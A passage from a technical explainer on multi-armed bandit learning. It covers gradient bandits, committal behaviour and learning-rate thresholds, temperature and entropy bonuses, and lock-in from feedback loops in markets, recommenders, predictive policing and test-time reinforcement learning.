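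Fan and Glynn propose a remedy that adds less regret: multiply UCB's exploration by a factor of $1+b$. Average regret is still logarithmic but larger by about the same factor. The exponent that determines how quickly longer bad runs become less likely also grows by that factor. With $b = 1$, the Lai–Robbins regret of 68 over a million rounds in the running example would rise to about 135. A stretch on B ten times as long would then be about 1/440 as likely, instead of 1/20. The extra exploration also protects against wrong assumptions. With $b = 1$, UCB designed for a variance of 1 keeps its logarithmic regret as long as the true variance is no more than 2.

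## What does temperature do when softmax is applied to learned preferences?

The learners described so far mostly apply softmax to estimates of the arms' means. A *gradient bandit* applies it to numbers called *preferences*, which start equal and are raised or lowered after each reward. Preferences do not estimate anything, and only the differences between them affect the choice probabilities. In this kind of learner, raising a fixed temperature has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. It makes long stretches on the wrong arm rarer but slows down all learning.

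### How the preferences move

Write $\theta_a$ for the preference of arm $a$, and let the temperature be 1 for now, so that $p_a$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$. After pulling arm $c$ and receiving a reward $r$, the learner sets

$$\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c + \eta\,(1-p_c)\,r, \qquad \theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \eta\,p_a\,r \;\text{ for every other arm } a,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. On average, this step points in the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. The rule is the simplest of the *policy gradient* methods, which are widely used in reinforcement learning.

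Suppose $\eta = 0.5$ in the running example, and the learner first pulls B and gets a reward of 1. Both probabilities were 0.5, so B's preference rises to 0.25 and A's falls to −0.25. B's probability is now 62%. If the learner pulls B again and gets another 1, B's preference rises by 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19, A's falls by the same amount, and B's probability reaches 71%. If it instead pulls A and gets a 1, A's preference rises by 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31 and B's falls by the same amount, which puts A slightly ahead, at 53%.

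A reward from the less likely arm therefore moves the preferences further, but the learner collects such rewards less often. A reward of 0 changes nothing, so pulling B never lowers its preference. B's preference falls relative to A's only when the learner pulls A and gets a nonzero reward.

On average, A's preference rises in each round by

$$p_A \cdot \eta\,p_B \cdot 0.6 \;-\; p_B \cdot \eta\,p_A \cdot 0.5 \;=\; \eta\,p_A\,p_B\,\Delta.$$

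This is always positive, so the average update favours the better arm whatever the current probabilities are. But it is about 25 times smaller when A's probability is 1% than when it is 50%. If A's probability fell to 0.1% and every update equalled its average, a learner with $\eta = 0.5$ would need about 10,000 rounds to bring it back to 50%.

### Baselines and committal behaviour

Many gradient bandits subtract a *baseline* $b$ from every reward before updating. This changes individual updates but not the average update, because the baseline's effect on an arm's preference when the learner pulls that arm cancels, on average, with its effect when the learner pulls the others. With $b = -1$, rewards of 0 and 1 count as 1 and 2, so the learner raises the preference of whatever arm it has just pulled, even after a failure. With $b = 2$, they count as −2 and −1, so the learner lowers the preference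 of every arm it tries, even after a success. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls the effect of a low baseline *committal* behaviour and that of a high one *non-committal*.

Researchers had mostly explained baselines as a way to make the updates less noisy. To test whether baselines also affect learning in other ways, Chung and colleagues used three arms with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the learner with most of its probability on the worst arm. They compared two baselines, one 0.5 above and one 0.5 below the value that minimises the variance of the updates, so both gave the same variance. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline ended on the best arm. Some runs with the lower baseline, and some with the minimum-variance baseline, ended on the arm with reward 0.7.

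Those runs used the *natural policy gradient*, a more aggressive relative of the gradient bandit. It divides each step by the probability of the arm just pulled, which in a bandit comes to

$$\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c + \eta\,\frac{r-b}{p_c},$$

with the other preferences unchanged. An arm that the learner already pulls almost every time still gains about $\eta(r-b)$ per pull, whereas the gradient bandit's steps shrink with $1-p_c$.

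This small difference determines whether the learner can lock in permanently. Suppose B's reward is always 0.5, with $\eta = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. If a natural-gradient learner keeps pulling B, B's preference grows by at least 0.25 each time and A's probability shrinks exponentially. By the summability test from the discussion of cooling schedules, the learner may never try A. Multiplying the probabilities of choosing B in each round shows that about 8% of runs never pull A. A gradient bandit that keeps pulling B reduces A's probability only to about $2/t$ by round $t$. The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so the learner is certain to try A again.

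Chung and colleagues studied two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. They proved that in this case the natural gradient with any negative baseline has a positive probability of permanent lock-in. They also tested it with a baseline of −1, doing 100 runs of 200 rounds at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that had settled on the zero-reward arm rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

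*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general test. If a learner pulls the same arm for ever and the total probability of the other arms shrinks like $t^{-\alpha}$, its *committal rate* on that arm is $\alpha$. A learner is guaranteed to reach the best arm only if its committal rate on every worse arm is at most 1. The gradient bandit's rate is exactly 1, and the natural gradient's is infinite. A low rate is not enough, since a learner that never changes its preferences has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

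Mei and colleagues also found a trade-off between speed and reliability. If the learner could compute the average update exactly, without sampling, the natural gradient would be far better, because its shortfall from the best reward shrinks exponentially, while the gradient bandit's shrinks only like $1/t$. When the learner has to sample, the gradient bandit does better. A learner that commits equally fast to good and bad arms either reaches the best arm with certainty, but no faster than $1/t$, or converges faster but sometimes settles on the wrong arm. They proved this for rewards without noise, so the trade-off comes from sampling the arms, not from noisy payouts.

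Two repairs are known for the natural gradient. The first is to subtract a baseline equal to the expected reward under the current probabilities. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the learner then reaches the best arm with certainty. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so the paper attributes the improvement to less aggressive steps. The proof sets both the baseline and the step size from the arms' true means, which a bandit learner doesn't know. The second repair, from Chung and colleagues, is to choose arms by a separate rule that gives each arm a minimum probability, and to correct the updates for the difference between that rule and the learner's own probabilities. The minimum may shrink over time, but more slowly than $t^{-1/2}$. An epsilon-greedy rule with a fixed $\varepsilon$ satisfies this.

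### Any constant learning rate finds the best arm eventually

The gradient bandit has a committal rate of exactly 1, which puts it on the borderline, and for a long time nobody had proved that it reaches the best arm. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that it does for small constant learning rates, of order $\Delta^2/K^{3/2}$. They showed that the updates keep every arm's probability from falling faster than about $1/t$, which they call weak exploration. They also claimed logarithmic regret, but later researchers found a gap in that argument.

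*Small steps no more* (2025), from largely the same group, then removed the limit on the learning rate. With any constant $\eta$, however large, the probability of choosing the best arm goes to 1 in almost every run. The group's proof assumes that no two arms have the same mean, which they think is unnecessary.

With two arms, the first step is to rule out permanent lock-in. Suppose the learner pulls A only finitely often. Then the probabilities of pulling A have a finite sum. A's preference changes by a bounded amount at each of its finitely many pulls, and by at most $\eta p_A$ at each pull of B, so it stays bounded. B's preference also stays bounded, because it changes by at most $\eta(1-p_B) = \eta p_A$ at each of its own pulls. But if both preferences are bounded, A's probability stays above some positive number, so the sum is infinite, a contradiction. The same contradiction arises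 if the learner pulls B only finitely often.

We still need to show that A wins. Let $S$ be the sum of $p_A p_B$ over all rounds so far. The expected updates over those rounds add up to an increase of $\eta\Delta S$ in A's preference. The variance of each update is at most $\eta^2 p_A p_B$, so chance has moved the preference by roughly $\eta\sqrt{S}$ in either direction. $S$ grows without limit, because if it stayed bounded, the preferences would settle, both arms would keep a fixed positive probability, and $S$ would keep growing. Since $S$ grows faster than $\sqrt{S}$, the expected increase eventually outweighs the effect of chance.

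Since B's probability goes to zero in almost every run, its average over runs also goes to zero, and regret is sublinear. A gradient bandit with a constant learning rate thus avoids both permanent lock-in and linear regret. No fixed temperature avoids both when softmax is applied to empirical means.

But a large learning rate can make A very unlikely to be chosen before the upward push overtakes chance. The push overtakes chance when $S$ is around $1/\Delta^2$, and by then chance may have moved A's preference by around $\eta/\Delta$. If $\eta$ is half the gap, that shift is 0.5, which hardly matters. If $\eta$ is five times the gap, the shift is 5, and since B's preference moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, A's probability can be as low as $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000.

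### How long "eventually" takes

Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found a sharp threshold for regret in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*. For two arms with rewards between −1 and 1, it lies near $\eta = \Delta$, where the learning rate equals the gap between the arms' mean rewards. Below the threshold, regret is logarithmic on every problem with that gap. Above it, regret on some problems grows at least roughly like $T^{1-\Delta/\eta}$.

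Their hard case makes the threshold easy to see. Let B always pay 0, and let A pay +1 with probability 0.55 and −1 otherwise, so that the gap is 0.1. Only pulls of A change the preferences. If A's probability is small, the learner waits on average about $p_B/p_A$ rounds between pulls of A. A reward of +1 divides this wait by about $e^{2\eta}$, and a reward of −1 multiplies it by the same factor. On average, each pull of A therefore multiplies the wait by

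$$0.55\,e^{-2\eta} + 0.45\,e^{2\eta}.$$

At $\eta = 0.05$ this factor is 0.995, so the average wait gets slightly shorter with each pull. At $\eta = 0.5$ it is 1.43, so the average wait gets longer. It passes 1 at $\eta = 0.1003$, just above the gap.

Most runs find A quickly even at $\eta = 0.5$. The average wait grows because in a minority of runs A starts badly and the learner avoids it for a very long time. By a standard calculation for random walks, the share of runs in which the wait exceeds $W$ rounds falls roughly like $W^{-\Delta/\eta}$. Making $W$ ten times as large reduces this share to about 1% of its previous value at $\eta = \Delta/2$, but only to about 63% at $\eta = 5\Delta$.

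Baudry and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations at each of four learning rates. Rewards were ±1, with a mean of 0.1 for A and 0 for B. The table shows the share of runs that lost more reward than a learner choosing at random loses on average.

| Learning rate | After 5,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (half the gap) | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 (the gap) | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
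| 0.2 (twice the gap) | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 (five times the gap) | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

The figures fit the rule for the waits fairly well. Doubling the number of rounds should multiply the share by $2^{-\Delta/\eta}$, which is 0.25, 0.5, 0.71 and 0.87 for the four rows. The actual factors between 10,000 and 20,000 rounds were 0.3, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.88, though the smallest entry rests on only six runs. If the rule keeps holding, the share in the last row will not drop below 1% until about round 18 billion. All of these runs would eventually return to A, so the lock-in is long but not permanent.

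A small learning rate has its own cost. For two arms the regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1+4\eta\Delta T)}{2\eta} + \frac{\Delta}{2\eta(\Delta-\eta C_\eta)},$$

provided that $\eta C_\eta < \Delta$, where $C_\eta$ is a number slightly above 1 for small $\eta$. The second term limits what the learner loses in runs that go wrong. The first is the ordinary price of learning and is roughly proportional to $1/\eta$. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and a million rounds, the bound is about 120 at $\eta = 0.05$ and about 1,120 at $\eta = 0.0037$.

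The value 0.0037 is $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$, which Baudry and colleagues recommend when the gap is unknown. It guarantees regret of order at most $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ on every two-armed problem. To guarantee logarithmic regret, the learner needs to know a lower bound on the gap, as it does with a decreasing $\varepsilon$ or cooled softmax.

The threshold also depends on the size of the rewards. If the mean of the squared reward is at most $s^2$ (and the same holds for higher powers), then $\eta C_\eta < \Delta/s^2$ is sufficient. In the running example, with rewards of 0 or 1, $s^2$ is 0.6 and the guarantee covers learning rates up to about 0.15.

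### More than two arms

With two arms, the average update always widens A's lead over B. With more arms it need not. The average change in an arm's preference is

$$\eta\,p_a\,(\mu_a - \bar\mu),$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the learner's current average reward. If many arms are poor, $\bar\mu$ is low, and both A and a nearly equal B gain. Each gains in proportion to its own probability, so whichever is ahead pulls further ahead.

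Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied this effect in a continuous-time model of the gradient bandit. The best arm has one close rival, which is worse by $\Delta$, and all the other arms are worse by 1. Early on, the learner cannot tell the two leaders apart. Chance gives one of them a small lead, which grows exponentially while the poor arms lose their probability. By the time the poor arms are negligible, one of the two leaders has nearly all the probability. Lattimore writes that the dynamics effectively "picks a winner" at random. From then on the problem has only two arms, but the learner may start it with nearly all its probability on the worse one.

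How random the pick is depends on the learning rate $\eta$. In an approximation that Lattimore uses to explain the proof, the difference between the two leaders' preferences soon follows a normal distribution whose mean is $2\Delta/\sqrt{\eta}$ times its standard deviation. With a gap $\Delta$ of 0.1 and $\eta = 0.1$, the rival is then ahead in about 26% of runs. With a gap of 0.01 and $\eta = 0.01$, it is ahead in about 42%. The figure drops to about 2% only when $\eta$ is as small as $\Delta^2$. A learning rate equal to the gap, which is about right for two arms, therefore leaves the choice between two similar leaders close to 50/50.

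By the theorem, regret grows linearly if $\eta$ is larger than a constant times $\Delta^2$ and the number of arms is at least a constant times $\ln(T/\Delta)$. Because of the second condition, the theorem applies to a fixed number of arms only for horizons up to an exponential function of that number, so it does not contradict the proof that any learning rate eventually succeeds. Lattimore's discrete-time simulations show the same random pick with a gap of 0.002, but suggest that the effect disappears with only three arms.

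Baudry and colleagues had already found that the learning rate must fall as the number of arms grows. The update of the best arm's preference does not depend on how many other arms share the remaining probability, so the learner commits just as fast when it has many more arms to try. They conjectured that the threshold for the learning rate lies near $2\Delta/K$. They ran a ten-armed test in which the best arm had a mean of 0.1, a second arm always paid 0 and the other eight always paid −1. Nearly every run either found the best arm or failed badly, and at $\eta = 0.5$ about 30% failed.

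Two further papers from 2026 prove positive results, though neither is of much practical use yet. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) carries the continuous-time guarantee over to the ordinary algorithm. Regret is at most of the order of $K\ln K \ln T/\eta$ if

$$\eta \;\leq\; \frac{\Delta^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\ln(KT)},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap. For ten arms with gaps between 0.1 and 1 and a million rounds, this allows a learning rate of about 0.000005. No preference could then change by more than about 5 in the whole run, and the bound is larger than the most the learner could possibly lose.

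*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for much larger learning rates, of order $\Delta/K$, which agrees with the conjecture. But its bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms. In the same example the constant exceeds $10^{14}$, so the bound is uninformative for runs shorter than $10^{14}$ steps.

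The exponential constant helps to reconcile the two sets of results. With a learning rate of order $\Delta/K$ and a small gap, the learner can incur regret at a constant rate for a time exponential in the number of arms, as in Lattimore's example, and still have logarithmic regret after that. Whether a rate of $\Delta/K$ is safe therefore depends on the horizon.

In Jia and Ouyang's theorem, the limit on $\eta$ also depends on the baseline. The limit is roughly inversely proportional to the mean squared reward after the learner subtracts the baseline. In the running example, this mean is at most 0.6 without a baseline, about 0.25 with a baseline of 0.55, and 2.8 with the committal baseline of −1. Compared with using no baseline, a baseline near the average reward thus allows more than twice the learning rate, and a baseline of −1 requires one nearly five times smaller.

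### Temperature as a learning rate

Now let the learner divide its preferences by a temperature, so that $p_a$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_a/\tau}$. The expected reward then responds to a change in any preference only $1/\tau$ times as strongly, and the gradient update becomes

$$\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c + \frac{\eta}{\tau}\,(1-p_c)\,r, \qquad \theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \frac{\eta}{\tau}\,p_a\,r.$$

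Write $\phi_a = \theta_a/\tau$ for the scaled preferences, which are what determines the probabilities. Dividing both updates by $\tau$ gives

$$\phi_c \leftarrow \phi_c + \frac{\eta}{\tau^2}\,(1-p_c)\,r, \qquad \phi_a \leftarrow \phi_a - \frac{\eta}{\tau^2}\,p_a\,r.$$

This is the original rule with temperature 1 and learning rate $\eta/\tau^2$. If all preferences start at zero and both learners get the same random draws, they have the same probabilities in every round. One factor of $1/\tau$ comes from the gradient and the other from dividing the preferences by $\tau$. A program that divides the preferences by $\tau$ but keeps the update for temperature 1 has an effective learning rate of $\eta/\tau$.

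Results about the learning rate therefore also apply to the temperature. A learner with $\eta = 0.5$, a gap of 0.1 and a temperature of 1 is in the last row of the table, where 15.5% of runs do worse than random choice after 20,000 rounds. Raising the temperature to $\tau = \sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, lowers the effective learning rate to 0.05. This puts the learner in the first row, where the share is 0.06%.

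A higher temperature slows learning in the runs that would have gone well anyway. Baudry and colleagues found that the regret of successful runs is roughly proportional to $1/\eta$, so these runs lose about ten times as much at the higher temperature. In this example, average regret is still lower. At $\tau = 1$, the failed runs alone add at least 155 to the average regret over 20,000 rounds, since each loses more than 1,000. At $\tau = 3.2$, the theorem limits the average over all runs to about 81.

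For two arms and rewards between −1 and 1, a safe temperature has to be above about $\sqrt{\eta/\Delta}$. With $\eta = 0.5$, that is 2.2 for a gap of 0.1 and 7.1 for a gap of 0.01, so the safe setting again depends on the unknown gap. Setting the temperature very high makes learning too slow. At $\tau = 100$, the effective learning rate is 0.00005, and after 20,000 rounds the learner would still pull A only about 51% of the time.

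When softmax is applied to empirical means with a fixed temperature, B keeps getting a share of the pulls forever. Preferences, however, have no upper limit. If A is better, its preference keeps growing and B's probability goes to zero. A higher temperature delays the commitment to one arm and makes it depend less on chance, but no fixed temperature prevents it.

Raising the temperature is not equivalent to lowering the learning rate when the preferences start unequal, because a higher temperature also makes the initial probabilities more equal. With Chung and colleagues' initial preferences of 0, 3 and 5, the best arm, which starts at 0, has an initial probability of 0.6% at $\tau = 1$ and 12% at $\tau = 3.2$. A smaller learning rate would leave it at 0.6%.

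Changing the temperature during a run also changes the choice probabilities immediately, which changing the learning rate does not. Suppose B has a probability of 70% at $\tau = 3.2$ and the learner lowers the temperature to 1. B's probability jumps to 94% without any new evidence. Cooling strengthens any existing lead, including a lucky one, and raising the temperature again would undo the jump. Lattimore suggests a learning rate that increases over time, since the tiny rate is needed mainly in the risky early phase. A learner that follows this advice should raise $\eta$ itself, because lowering $\tau$ would also magnify the current lead. It still has to estimate when the early phase is over, because it cannot tell whether the leading arm is the best one.

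### The entropy bonus

A learner can also be paid for staying random. With an *entropy bonus* of weight $\lambda$, it maximises

$$\sum_a p_a\,\mu_a + \lambda H, \qquad H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a,$$

where $H$ is the policy entropy, which is zero when one arm has all the probability and largest when all arms are equally likely. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_a$ to the same constant, because the probabilities must add up to 1, gives $\mu_a - \lambda \ln p_a = \text{constant}$, and therefore

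$$p_a = \frac{e^{\mu_a/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{\mu_b/\lambda}}.$$

The best policy under this objective is softmax applied to the true means, with $\lambda$ as the temperature. This policy gives every arm a positive probability, so it keeps pulling worse arms. In the running example with $\lambda = 0.05$, even a learner that learns perfectly sends 12% of its pulls to B, and so has the same long-run loss as softmax on empirical means at $\tau = 0.05$. Chung and colleagues make the general point that the bonus may keep a learner from settling on the wrong arm but also prevents it from settling completely on the right one.

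Adding a temperature $\tau$ to the preferences does not change this target. The preferences grow until $\theta_a/\tau$ matches $\mu_a/\lambda$, up to a constant that is the same for all arms. So $\lambda$ determines the final policy, and $\tau$ and $\eta$ determine how fast the learner reaches it.

The bonus also helps a neglected arm to recover, though less than one might expect. It changes the average update of A's preference from $\eta\,p_A p_B\,\Delta$ to

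$$\eta\,p_A\,p_B\,\bigl[\Delta + \lambda \ln(p_B/p_A)\bigr].$$

The learner knows its own probabilities, so it can compute the added part exactly and raise A's preference even in rounds when it pulls B. If A's probability is 0.1% and $\lambda = 0.05$, the term in brackets rises from 0.1 to about 0.45. But the whole expression is still proportional to $p_A$. At $\eta = 0.5$, recovery would take about 2,600 rounds with the bonus, compared with about 10,000 without it, again if the updates followed their averages exactly.

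A larger $\lambda$ speeds up the recovery but increases the permanent loss. At $\lambda = 0.1$, B would get 27% of the pulls in the long run. Reducing $\lambda$ over time removes the permanent loss, but it also removes the push toward a neglected arm, so the speed of the reduction matters, as it does with a cooling schedule. Using the bonus to counter entropy loss in language models is a separate matter, because they have an enormous number of possible outputs.

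## What if early choices change the later rewards or data?

In the cases so far, pulling A enough times would always have corrected a learner stuck on B. In many markets and data systems, outcomes are self-reinforcing because early choices change the later rewards or the data the learner sees. B can then become the better option because people happened to choose it first.

### Technologies that improve with use

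Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, worked out how this happens when two technologies compete and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The working paper was later published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, know the current payoffs exactly and keep whatever they choose. Half (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. In the small version below, $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the earlier adopters of each technology.

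| | Payoff of A | Payoff of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | $6 + 0.3\,n_A$ | $4 + 0.3\,n_B$ |
| Type S | $4 + 0.3\,n_A$ | $5 + 0.3\,n_B$ |

At first, type R adopts A and type S adopts B, so A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. Once A leads by 4, its extra payoff of 1.2 outweighs type S's preference for B, and everyone adopts A from then on. Once B leads by 7, everyone adopts B. A random walk that starts at zero reaches the first of these barriers before the second with probability 7/11, so A wins 64% of the time and B 36%. On average, 28 adopters settle the matter. (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains the same calculation, but its formula for equal numbers of the two types has A and B swapped.)

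If everyone adopts the same technology, the average payoff is 0.5 higher with A than with B. The market still locks in to B in more than a third of cases, even though nobody misjudges anything. When B leads by 50, even a type-R adopter would get 13 less from A than from B.

If adopters choose by softmax instead, one technology gets all the adopters from some point on, at any temperature. A fixed temperature prevented permanent lock-in earlier because the estimates were bounded, so every arm had a minimum probability. Here the payoff difference grows with the lead, so the trailing technology's probability shrinks exponentially and the sum of these probabilities is finite. A high temperature also makes A less likely to win, because the lead drifts further by chance before the payoffs start to matter. By a rough calculation, A wins about 61% of the time at $\tau = 10$ and 54% at $\tau = 100$.

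Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would send one adopter in twenty to the trailing technology forever, but the leader's advantage would still grow by an average of 0.9 adopters per round. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption eventually level off. If adoption makes a technology less attractive, for example by using up the best dam sites for hydroelectric power, the market ends up evenly split.

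Arthur's examples include the QWERTY keyboard and the petrol car, which competed with steam in the 1890s. Other economists dispute that the winners in such cases were inferior, and Arthur wrote that it remained to be shown how much of the real economy the theory describes.

### Users who attract similar users

Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, studied a platform that shows each new user one type of item, such as liberal or conservative news. A user who likes type $a$ gives a reward with probability $\mu_a$ when shown it, and other users give none. The platform cannot see what a user likes. The probability that the next user likes type $a$ is proportional to

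$$(S_a + \theta_a)^{\alpha},$$

where $S_a$ is the total reward from that type so far, $\theta_a$ is its initial popularity and $\alpha$ sets how strongly satisfied users attract similar ones.

The running example has means of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and here $\theta = 1$ for both arms and $\alpha = 1$. If B has given ten rewards and A none, only one user in twelve likes A. A pull of A then gives a reward 5% of the time, and a pull of B 46% of the time. The platform can win back A's audience by showing A to everyone, but A would need about 70 rounds on average to match B's total reward. If B had given 1,000 rewards, A would need about 14,000 rounds.

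UCB can fail completely in this model. Every time it shows A to someone who doesn't like it, A's estimate falls, while each reward from B brings in more users who like B. UCB returns to a neglected arm less and less often, and each time it returns to A, the user is less likely to like A. Shah and colleagues proved that, with positive probability, the best arm never gives a reward, so regret is linear.

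Random exploration is not enough either. Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and the platform tosses a coin every round, which is what softmax does at an infinite temperature. In about 22% of runs, A never gives a reward, a figure found by multiplying the chances that B rather than A gives each successive reward. In those runs, the platform keeps showing A half the time, but the people who like A have stopped coming.

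Shah and colleagues' remedy, *balanced exploration*, shows the type with the smallest total reward so far until every type has collected a set number of rewards. This keeps the audience mixed. The platform then commits to the type that needed the fewest pulls to reach that number. The table shows how regret, measured against always choosing the best arm, grows for the two arms in the example. The entry for balanced exploration leaves out powers of $\ln\ln T$, and those for random exploration are lower bounds.

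| Rule | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $\ln^2 T$ | $\ln^2 T$ |
| UCB | $T$ | $T$ |
| Explore at random, then commit | $T^{0.45}$ | $T$ |
| Balanced exploration | $\ln^2 T$ | $\ln^2 T$ |

The best possible rate at $\alpha = 1$ is $\ln^2 T$ rather than $\ln T$ because even a careful learner needs about $\ln T$ rewards from B to rank the arms, and those rewards attract users who like B. Some of these users keep arriving long after the platform has switched to A.

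In simulations with means of 0.5 and 0.3 and $\alpha = 1$, random exploration followed by commitment did as badly as UCB, while balanced exploration did well without careful tuning. A refined version that drops poor arms early was very sensitive to the width of its confidence bounds. But the guarantee for balanced exploration concerns very long horizons. It collects $\ln T$ rewards from each arm, multiplied by a factor that may grow as slowly as $\ln\ln T$. With that factor and a million rounds, it collects about 36 rewards per arm. If the means are 0.6 and 0.5, the platform would then commit to the wrong arm in nearly one run in five, by a rough calculation.

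### Records that follow the patrols

Early choices can also distort the data while the world stays the same. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends police to areas with many recorded crimes. Each day an officer visits one of two areas, with probability proportional to each area's recorded total, and the software records a crime only where the officer goes. This process is an *urn model*, which works like drawing a ball at random from an urn, putting it back, and sometimes adding another of the same colour.

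If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits is random, and its distribution depends only on the initial records. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the higher-crime area's share of visits approaches 100%, though a split in proportion to crime would give it 52%. By a rough calculation that starts with one recorded crime in each area, it would take about $10^{22}$ recorded crimes for that area's share to reach 99%. After 10,000 recorded crimes, early luck would still leave the safer area with more than half the visits in about three runs out of ten.

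A learner that maximised the number of crimes found should choose the second area every time. The police in this model instead want to match patrols to crime, and they fail because the software keeps totals rather than averages per visit.

The urn rule is a softmax in which each area's score is the logarithm of its count and the temperature is 1. Here a higher temperature does help. At a temperature $\tau$ above 1, the ratio of visits settles at

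$$\left(\frac{0.11}{0.10}\right)^{1/(\tau-1)}.$$

At $\tau = 1.1$, the second area gets 72% of the visits. At $\tau = 2$, it gets 52%, exactly its share of crime. Visits match crime shares at this temperature for any pair of rates. Below 1, one area ends up with all the visits, and it may be the safer one. Temperature can prevent lock-in here because a new record raises the logarithm of a large count less than that of a small one, whereas in Arthur's model every adopter adds the same 0.3.

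Ensign and colleagues instead correct the data. If the software sends the officer to an area 90% of the time, it discards 90% of the crimes found there. If the officer visits the two areas with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the software adds a crime from the first with probability $p_1 \cdot 0.10 \cdot p_2$ and one from the second with probability $p_2 \cdot 0.11 \cdot p_1$. The visiting probabilities cancel from the ratio of these two, much as Exp3 cancels them by dividing.

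They tested this in simulations based on drug-crime data from Oakland, not in a live deployment. For the two areas with the most past incidents, the estimated crime rates implied sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but the urn model sent all of them there. Results from PredPol, a commercial system, varied widely over 300 simulated years, but with the correction they fluctuated around the right share. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the runaway effect but did not remove it. The correction assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful.

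### Recommendations

A recommender system learns from clicks on the items it shows, and those items may also change what people like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models how users' interests drift to extremes in response to recommendations. A perfectly accurate recommendation model often speeds up this drift. The best remedies in the analysis are continuous random exploration and a pool of candidate items that grows at least linearly over time. The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe users' interests directly. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a long-term loss of diversity, for individual users and across all users, and leaves remedies to future work.

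*PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a field experiment at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. Researchers removed fresh content from one group's recommendations for a long period and removed the same amount of randomly chosen content for a comparison group. The paper reports that the long-term gain in user retention from fresh content outweighed the short-term loss from exploring it. The experiment measures the overall value of fresh content, so the gain could come from better estimates, the novelty itself or both.

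*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives a more specific explanation for its results. The intervention forced the system to take in fresh, informative data, which corrected its wrong estimates of users' preferences. The system then left a poor equilibrium and matched content to users better in the long run. If this explanation is right, wrong estimates had locked the system in, and exploration can undo that kind of lock-in.

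### Rewards for agreeing with the majority

The feedback between choices and rewards is strongest when the learner's own choices are the only source of reward. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a language model samples several answers to a problem without being given the solution, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analysed when such training collapses onto a single answer.

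They treat one problem with $n$ possible answers as a gradient bandit that follows its average update. In the simplest version, an answer's reward is its own current probability, which is the chance that another sample agrees with it. Exploration enters as a term with weight $c$ that pulls the policy towards equal probabilities. There are three regimes:

- If $c$ is below $1/n$, only policies concentrated on one answer are stable. Almost every run ends on the answer that was most likely at the start.
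- If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, every run ends with all answers equally likely.
- In between, the starting policy decides which of the two happens.

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.278.

Raising the sampling temperature does not prevent lock-in. It only changes how fast lock-in happens, just as it rescales the learning rate of a gradient bandit. Hwang and Hwang ran 64 simulations with temperatures from 0.6 to 2, and 62 of them collapsed onto the same answer. In one set, the leading answer reached a probability of 99.9% after 950 steps at $\tau = 1$, 300 at $\tau = 1.2$ and 100 at $\tau = 2$.

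The highest temperature collapsed soonest, even though a higher temperature slows learning, because Hwang and Hwang measured collapse at temperature 1, whatever temperature they had used for sampling. Computing probabilities from the same preferences at temperature 1 raises the sampling probabilities to the power $\tau$ (and rescales them to add up to 1), which makes the policy look sharper. At $\tau = 2$, the leading answer needs only about 97% of the sampling probability to measure as 99.9%.

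The last stretch, from 97% to 99.9%, takes about thirty times as long as reaching 97%, because with plain gradient steps the probability left for the other answers shrinks only like $1/t$. Raising the temperature to $\tau = 2$ slows learning only by a factor of $\tau^2 = 4$. The collapse time is therefore roughly proportional to $\tau^2 \cdot 1000^{1/\tau}$. The predicted times at $\tau = 1.2$ and $\tau = 2$ are 46% and 13% of the time at $\tau = 1$, compared with 32% and 11% in the simulation. However, the policy that draws the samples would take at least four times as long to reach 99.9% at $\tau = 2$ as at $\tau = 1$.

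An entropy bonus can prevent collapse. With fixed rewards, a bonus of weight $\lambda$ leads to a softmax over the arms' true means. Here an answer's mean reward is its own probability, so the final policy must satisfy $p_i \propto e^{p_i/\lambda}$. This equation can have several solutions, and Hwang and Hwang calculated where they exist for the natural policy gradient.

| Possible answers | Evenly spread policy is stable above $\lambda =$ | Collapsed policies disappear above $\lambda =$ |
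|---|---|---|
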